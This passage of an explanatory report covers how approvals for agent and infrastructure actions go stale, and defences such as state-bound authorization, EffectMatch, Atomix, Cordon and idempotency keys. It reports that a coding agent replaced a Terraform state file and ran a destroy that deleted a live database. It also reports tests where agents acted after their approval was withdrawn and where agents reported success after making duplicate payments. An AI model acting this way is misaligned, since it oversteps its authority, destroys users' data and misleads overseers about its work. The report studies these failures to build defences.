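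Applying one plan therefore invalidates every other plan based on the same state. HashiCorp recommends that teams have only one plan awaiting approval at a time. Its hosted service discards stale plans automatically. It may also discard a plan that nobody confirms within a few weeks, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

The check can reject a plan unnecessarily. The user who started the forum thread had two workflows that shared part of their configuration. After one ran, Terraform rejected the other's plan, although the content of the shared state hadn't changed.

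The check also misses some changes that matter, because it compares Terraform's record only with an earlier version of the same record. Suppose a plan deletes an unused server. After the review, a colleague moves a customer service to that server by hand. Terraform's record stays the same, so the check passes, and applying the plan deletes the server.

Changes made outside Terraform, called configuration drift, are common. *RIVA* (2026), which uses language models to detect drift, lists manual fixes, automatic scaling and emergency repairs among the causes. A new plan would reveal some of these changes, because Terraform reads the real settings before it plans. It wouldn't reveal the customer service if Terraform tracks the server but not the programs on it.

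A team can also lose the protection if it reviews one plan and Terraform creates another when making the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the effect may then differ from the earlier plan, and advises teams to check the final plan again. For teams that skip the confirmation, HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* recommends making sure that nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform.

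### A deletion with the wrong state file

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to deploy a new website. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything, including infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources to be created and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

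He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice that the agent then replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live servers and database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club.

The agent said it would run `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the live platform, its automatic backups, and two and a half years of students' work. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database a day later.

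`terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, which was the duplicates before the agent replaced the file and the live platform afterwards. If Grigorev had approved a saved plan for deleting the duplicates, Terraform should have refused to apply it after the replacement, because the old state had a different lineage. A plan made after the replacement would have listed the database among the deletions, giving him a chance to notice.

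Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one computer.

### Tags, digests and altered settings

A deployment's configuration often names the software to run by a tag, such as `shop:1.4`. A tag is a label in a registry, the server that stores container images. Unless the registry forbids it, anyone with permission to upload images can move the tag to a different image. Machines look up the tag when they download the image, so if a reviewer approves `shop:1.4` on Monday, a machine that downloads it on Tuesday may get different software, even though nobody has edited the configuration.

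An address that contains a digest, such as `shop@sha256:` followed by the digest, can't point to new content. The digest covers a list of the image's parts, and the list contains a digest of each part. The machine that downloads the image computes these digests again and rejects anything that doesn't match. Somebody can still delete the image from the registry, but can't replace it unnoticed. The team has to edit the configuration for every security update, though this also lets a reviewer see the update.

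Even when the image is fixed, the settings around it may change. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a cluster of machines, lets administrators install admission rules that may alter a configuration before the cluster stores it. These rules may add a memory limit, for example, or a second container that collects logs, and someone who reviews only the submitted file won't see these additions.

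A team can have the cluster apply these rules in a trial run without storing the result. The reviewer can then compare the altered configuration with the one in use. But administrators may change a rule between the trial and the real deployment, and other programs may keep adjusting the settings afterwards. An autoscaler, for instance, changes the number of copies of a program as traffic rises and falls.

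### What a Git commit fixes

Git identifies each commit by a digest that covers the name and content of every file in the project, the commit's author, date and message, and the digests of the commits it builds on. Two people with the same commit digest therefore have the same files and history. Git still uses SHA-1 by default, although researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. It checks for the known attack and can use SHA-256 instead.

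A patch determines less of the result in advance than a commit does, because it describes only the difference between two versions. Suppose a project calls `remove_old(30)` to delete files older than 30 days. Ana writes a patch that makes the function count in hours and changes every existing call from 30 to 720. Her reviewer checks all the calls and approves the patch.

Meanwhile, Ben writes a patch that adds a file, `backup.py`, which calls `remove_old(30)` to delete backups older than 30 days. His reviewer looks up the function, sees that it counts in days, and approves too.

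| Version of the project | Unit | Call in `backup.py` | Backups deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Days | None | None |
| With Ana's patch | Hours | None | None |
| With Ben's patch | Days | `remove_old(30)` | Older than 30 days |
| With both patches | Hours | `remove_old(30)` | Older than 30 hours |

Git merges the patches without a conflict because they change different files. The project now deletes almost all of its backups, although neither reviewer made a mistake. The team can tell from the merged version's new commit digest that nobody has reviewed exactly this version, but not that anything is wrong with it.

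### Cancelled approvals and merge queues

GitHub and GitLab can cancel a patch's approval when somebody pushes new changes to it. This prevents an author or agent from getting approval for harmless code and then adding something else. It doesn't help with Ana's and Ben's patches, because neither changed after its review.

A stricter rule requires each author to update their patch with the latest main branch and test the result before merging. Once Ana's patch is merged, Ben has to update his. If the team also cancels approvals after every update, a reviewer looks at Ben's patch again, this time with the function counting in hours. Santos-Grueiro's CXI similarly ties a patch's authorization to the commit the patch starts from.

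This gets expensive when many patches are waiting. With *n* approved patches, the first merge makes the other *n* − 1 out of date, the next merge makes *n* − 2 out of date, and so on. If authors update their patches after every merge, the total number of updates is:

**(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2**

Ten patches need 45 updates, each of which may require new tests and a new approval.

A merge queue does this automatically. It combines each patch with the main branch and the patches ahead of it in the queue, runs the tests on that combination, and merges the patch only if they pass. The tests therefore cover the version that the project will contain. But nobody reviews that version, so the queue would stop Ben's patch only if a test checked the age of the deleted backups.

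A merge queue also doesn't control what the build downloads afterwards. Without a lockfile, the tests and the build may use different versions of the same package. Because a lockfile is part of the commit, changes to the versions it lists appear in the diff.

### Checking the recorded state again

Like the UT Austin design, several systems from 2026 record the state an approval depends on and refuse to act if it has changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a payment for invoice 4711. If the company blocks the supplier after somebody has approved the payment, the approval no longer works, even though the invoice and the amount are the same. *AID-Guard* (2026) and *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also check whether the state has changed before they let an action take effect.

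The most detailed study, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), collects 17 security notices about flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, a Claude Code user approved a plugin at a fixed commit, but the product ran the latest version of a branch with the same name. In the other five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on, such as a script's content, had changed. Thirteen of the notices concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are in general.

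The proposed rule is that an action may take effect only if at least one approval *J* passes five tests at that moment:

**live(J) ∧ current(J) ∧ ready(J) ∧ bound(J) ∧ eligible(J)**

An approval is live if nobody has withdrawn it, current if the facts it relied on are still true, ready if the steps it was waiting for are complete, bound if the action is exactly the approved one, and eligible if nobody has cancelled the part of the work it belongs to.

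A single approval has to pass all five tests. Suppose somebody approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket is then updated to version 8, and somebody approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. A carelessly written program could let the change through because the first approval is still in force and the second names the current version, even though neither approval permits the change. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed test cases, not in the 17 notices.

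The state can change just after a program checks it, so the service that holds the data has to check the state and make the agent's change in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro compared this with checking the resource shortly beforehand. Of 12 actions that lacked valid approval, the earlier check let nine through and the indivisible step let none through. Both allowed all 12 valid actions. The full process took about 50 milliseconds, of which Santos-Grueiro's program for choosing a valid approval took less than one on average.

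### Whether agents notice the change

Even a capable model may not notice that its approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the agents finished the task with an action that was no longer authorized.

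| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of its runs. The first column is partly unfair to the agents, since in many tasks they had no way to discover the change. But in 14 cases they could have discovered it by rereading the data. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of these cases, and Gemma in 13.

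The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so sending one makes sense, but it isn't sufficient because somebody may withdraw an approval after the agent's last check. In a separate test, agents fixed a bug and published the result to a live Git repository. When the repository didn't check for a withdrawn approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published without authorization in all 12 runs. Their code passed the tests every time, so a team that looked only at the test results would have counted these runs as successes.

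When the repository did check, it refused all 12 attempts. After 11 of those refusals, the agent published to another location it had separate approval for, as its instructions suggested. A refusal therefore doesn't have to end the task if the agent has a permitted alternative.

### Approvals that expire before anyone can use them

Refusing to act on a changed state wastes few approvals if the state seldom changes. In Santos-Grueiro's load test, 16 workers each got approval to change the same item at the same time. The first change gave the item a new version, which invalidated the other 15 approvals. This happened in all 600 rounds, so 9,000 of the 9,600 approvals were useless. When the workers changed different items, almost all succeeded, provided their approvals stayed valid long enough.

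Approvals with very short lifetimes can also expire before they are used. In one setup, a worker typically needed 342 milliseconds to use its approval, so almost all approvals valid for 100 milliseconds expired too soon. A longer lifetime solves this, but where the approval and the data belong to different services, it also lets the agent act for longer after somebody has withdrawn the approval. A longer lifetime doesn't help when the item has changed after approval.

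People are far slower than these workers. If the relevant state changes at random, once every *T* minutes on average, the chance that it is still the same after a review of *t* minutes is:

**e^(−t/T)**

If the state changes every ten minutes on average, an approval that takes half an hour has a 5% chance of still being valid, and one that takes two minutes has an 82% chance. If the state changes only once a day, even the half-hour approval has a 98% chance. Each refusal of an outdated approval also produces another request, and reviewers who get too many requests tend to stop reading them.

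The best way to reduce these refusals is to record only what the approval depends on. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, changing a field the agent had never read invalidated its approval, because the rule covered the whole ticket. Agents even invalidated their own approvals by making two approved changes in a row to the same ticket. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that at first required an authorization record with the same identifier as before. Another program sometimes issued an equivalent record with a new identifier, so the researchers changed the rule to compare what the records permit.

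But a narrow record can leave out something important. A record for Ben's patch that covered only `backup.py` would have missed the change to the function that file calls. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent nine credits of its daily limit of ten. Two agents each request a transfer of one credit, from different accounts. Each transfer is within the limit when the system checks it, and neither affects the other's account, but together they bring the total to 11. The record has to include the team's total spending as well as the accounts.

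A system could avoid the conflict by stopping all other work until the reviewer has decided, but then unrelated actions would have to wait too. Peng and Wu instead have the system either check the total again after the approval or reserve the credit while the reviewer decides. With a reservation, the other agent can't spend the last credit, so the approval remains usable.

Reserving a credit causes little disruption, but a team can't freeze its live servers for an afternoon while somebody reads a Terraform plan. If a server fails during the review, an engineer has to repair it immediately, and the plan may then no longer match the servers.

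## Whether effects outside the machine can be held back

Caper's trial runs have no network access, but many tasks need it. An agent that handles invoices has to pay suppliers, and one that answers customers has to send messages. A reviewer can see the effects of such actions before they are final only if some system holds those effects back.

### What can be undone and what can only wait

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's effects by whether a later action can undo them and whether the system can postpone them. The table simplifies these classes.

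| Kind of effect | Example | What a system can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An edit to a private file | Make the change, and restore the old version if the reviewer rejects it |
| Delayable | An email that is ready to send | Keep it in a queue until the reviewer accepts it |
| Compensable | A hotel booking with a cancellation fee | Make the booking, and cancel it for the fee if necessary |
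| Irreversible | An email that somebody has read | Nothing |

The email appears twice because a system can hold it back only until it leaves.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea of compensation to database research from 1987, which split a long task into steps and gave each step an action that offsets it. Offsetting an effect is weaker than undoing it. A customer who gets a refund after a double charge has still gone without the money for a while.

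Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Once someone has read a public post, deleting it can't meet the last condition.

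Undoing a change can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy always erased the other person's change. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the other person's change, but when both had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

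It is often unclear which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labeled 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change. Most published designs don't address this question. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

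### Invoice 4711 and the extra notification

Databases can hold back their own changes. A program can group several changes into a transaction, and the database makes either all of them permanent or none. Other users normally don't see the changes until they are permanent. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, uses transactions to compare a command's effects with the approved ones before the changes become permanent.

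Suppose a company approves a single change, setting the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right command. But the database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when certain data changes, and it also adds a row to a notifications table. Nothing in the command shows this, and the database reports success.

EffectMatch proceeds as follows:

1. The company's software lists the approved changes, *A*, before the command runs. EffectMatch ties this list to the current state and to a single execution.
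2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every way in which the command could cause a lasting change.
3. It runs the command in a transaction and keeps the transaction open.
4. It reads the observed changes, *E*, from records that the database makes of every write.
5. It compares the two lists.

**A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}**

**E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711}**

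The lists differ, so EffectMatch cancels the transaction. This undoes both changes and leaves the invoice pending. EffectMatch also stores its decision, so that a later program doesn't continue as if somebody had paid the invoice. The company can then approve the notification too, or change the trigger.

The comparison has three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What happens to the open transaction |
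|---|---|---|
| Exact | The record of changes is complete, and *E* = *A* | EffectMatch makes the changes permanent |
| Diverged | The record is complete, and *E* ≠ *A* because a change is extra, missing or different | EffectMatch undoes everything |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete | EffectMatch undoes everything |

### Why every route has to be watched or blocked

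A matching list proves little if the record is incomplete. If the trigger also changed a second database that EffectMatch doesn't monitor, *E* could still equal *A*.

EffectMatch therefore checks the routes by which the agent's database account could cause a lasting change, such as tables, triggers, stored functions, network connections and links to other databases. It runs the command only if it can record or block every one. It repeats the check just before making the changes permanent, in case someone has changed the account's permissions in the meantime.

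When the researchers deliberately left the extra write out of the record, EffectMatch accepted the wrong result in all 20 runs.

This full check of routes is available only for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and works only after an administrator has registered the database's tables, triggers and functions. The check adds about 15 milliseconds to an operation, but preparing the database probably takes far more effort, because any unregistered function blocks the command.

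### Results on 206 tasks and on 39 planted faults

The researchers tested EffectMatch on 206 public tasks in which an agent changes the records of a simulated shop, support desk or travel company. They ran every task three times normally, three times with one write left out and three times with one write repeated. EffectMatch accepted all 618 normal runs. The faults caused a wrong result in 492 runs, and EffectMatch accepted none of those runs, whereas ordinary execution accepted them all.

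The approved changes for these tasks came from an earlier successful run. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can enforce a list of changes, but not that anyone could have written the list beforehand.

For 12 tasks, the researchers wrote the approved result beforehand, using only the customer's request, the initial records and the business rules. In one task, a customer has ordered a phone and a phone case and wants to cancel whatever hasn't shipped. The phone has already arrived. In the approved result, the case is cancelled with a refund of 35, the order counts as partially cancelled, and nothing else changes. EffectMatch rejects a result with a refund of 36.

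The researchers planted four faults in each of these tasks: a missing write, a repeated write, a wrong value and an extra change. Of the 48 combinations, 39 gave a wrong result. The other nine were repeated writes that made no difference. EffectMatch rejected all 39 wrong results in each of three runs. A simpler system, which undoes changes only when a tool reports an error, accepted all of them.

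Three more tasks used a real PostgreSQL database with hidden triggers like the one in the invoice example. A rule that checked only the command accepted all 27 faulty runs, and EffectMatch rejected them all.

These are strong results, but the researchers chose the faults, so the tests don't show how often such faults occur in practice. The method also requires someone to state the right result in advance. That is feasible for a refund but hardly for "fix the failing test", where nobody knows beforehand which lines have to change. For such tasks, a reviewer has to judge the effects of a trial run without a list of expected effects.

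### Messages that wait in a queue

A mail server has nothing like an open transaction, but a system can hold back the request to send an email. In an example by Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. Their system, Atomix, makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, though the hotel charges a fee for cancelling. It queues the email and reports this to the agent. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and deletes the email.

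In a test with 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied only on compensation sent 400. Both delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. But Atomix relies on irreversible actions being classified correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, it sent 300 of the unwanted ones.

Holding an action in a queue doesn't work when the agent needs the result to continue. If it asks a supplier for a price, the message has to go out before the supplier can reply and the agent can compare offers. A queue also can't ensure that its actions either all succeed or all fail. If an email and a payment are both waiting, the email may go out and the bank may then refuse the payment. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program between the agent and the two services can prevent this, because the services would have to coordinate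 with each other.

### Cordon's check of a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back every outward action until it can check the task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigates why a service has failed. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message may contain information derived from the key.

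Cordon keeps the note in a private copy of the project and the message in a queue. For every queued action, it records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content draws on, and whether the agent has permission. It then checks the whole task against the user's intent and the company's rules. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards them, or asks the user about the action in question.

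Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent would break a rule unless stopped. Cordon stopped all 45 violations. With plain execution, all 45 occurred. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26.

Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapted defences, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks. They combined nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so they tested each defence on only five workflows, and they didn't test several defences together, as a company might use them. They also chose risks that a system can recognise by looking at a whole task, as Cordon does. This is good evidence that Cordon works on the failures it was designed for, but we can learn little from it about how common those failures are or how Cordon would handle others.

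Cordon seems to interfere little with ordinary work. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent's success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on another it was 100% either way.

### A payment request without a reply

A system that holds back a payment must eventually release it, and the reply may then get lost. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send a supplier 500 euros and stops waiting after 30 seconds without an answer. The request may never have arrived, the service may have made the payment and its reply been lost, or the request may be delayed and the payment made ten minutes later. The agent can't tell these cases apart.

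| What happened | If the agent gives up | If it sends the request again | If it first checks for the payment and sends again only if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No payment | One payment | One payment |
| The service paid, but the reply was lost | One payment | Two payments | One payment |
| The request is delayed, and the service pays after the check | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |

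In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that checking can't solve the last case. An agent that always gets the supplier paid must eventually resend a request that never arrived, say after ten minutes. If the request did arrive but takes eleven minutes, the agent has seen exactly the same thing at the ten-minute mark, so it resends the request and the supplier is paid twice, for a total of 1,000 euros.

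To rule out duplicates by checking, an agent must know the longest possible delay and wait that long, but few services publish such a limit. In Li's simulations, waiting two minutes almost always prevented a duplicate when the delay was 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, 16% of runs still ended in a duplicate after a wait of up to an hour.

Li tested nine models on tasks with simulated payments, emails and deployments. When only the reply to a request was lost, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. They caused one in 56% of runs when the request was delayed, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice, since in that case the agent received an ordinary confirmation and had no reason to suspect a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user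 who relied on the report wouldn't have known about the duplicate.

When a payment request gets no reply, EffectMatch treats the outcome as indeterminate. It doesn't resend the request, and it counts the approval as used and blocks all later steps until somebody finds out what happened. This is safe but can hold up work unnecessarily. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded its verdict, and the later steps stayed blocked every time.

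If the agent asks for a new approval instead, the reviewer sees a request to pay the same supplier the same amount. The request doesn't show whether the first payment went through.

### What idempotency keys solve

Many payment services offer a better solution, the idempotency key. This is an identifier that the agent or its harness creates for one payment and attaches to every attempt to make it. The service stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The agent can therefore repeat the request until it gets an answer, and learns from it whether the payment went through. This works in all three cases in the table.

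When Li made keys available for every action that could cause a duplicate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) combined keys with a check before each retry. The share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% in a simulated task with frequent faults, but they tested only one fairly small model, with 25 runs per method.

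Keys prevent duplicates only if the agent sends one with the first attempt and reuses it in every retry. In Li's tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and from both retries for which the agent had made up a new key. A harness can prevent this by creating the key itself and not letting the model change it.

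The service also has to accept keys, and many don't. Mansoor and colleagues note that without a key, checking before a retry still leaves a short period in which a duplicate can occur. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a payment protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its interface for agents' tools.

Services don't keep keys forever either. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a draft internet standard for these keys lets each service decide how long to keep them. A retry is safe only if:

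**longest possible time between the first attempt and the last retry < time the service keeps the key**

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the service recognises a request's key for 24 hours by default. If a payment request gets no reply on Friday evening and a person approves the retry on Monday, the service no longer recognises the key and may pay again. The time reviewers take to answer therefore counts towards the limit.

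A key also doesn't prevent incorrect payments. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the key only stops that payment from being repeated.

### Services that nobody can hold open

EffectMatch can't keep a transaction open on a server that doesn't support this, but it can restrict what the agent sends, read the result afterwards and block later steps. The researchers tested this on GitHub issues, which are entries in a project's list of tasks and faults. In 40 runs, they changed an issue's title separately from the agent's request. EffectMatch detected the wrong title every time and blocked the next step, but it didn't restore the title and couldn't determine who had changed it by reading the issue.

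Chen and colleagues report a similar limit for Cordon, which can't hold back effects from plugins it doesn't support or from tools whose effects it can't observe.

The evidence supports exact checks only inside a boundary declared in advance, such as a prepared database. The company's record of a payment can lie inside that boundary, but the supplier who receives the money and ships the goods is outside it.
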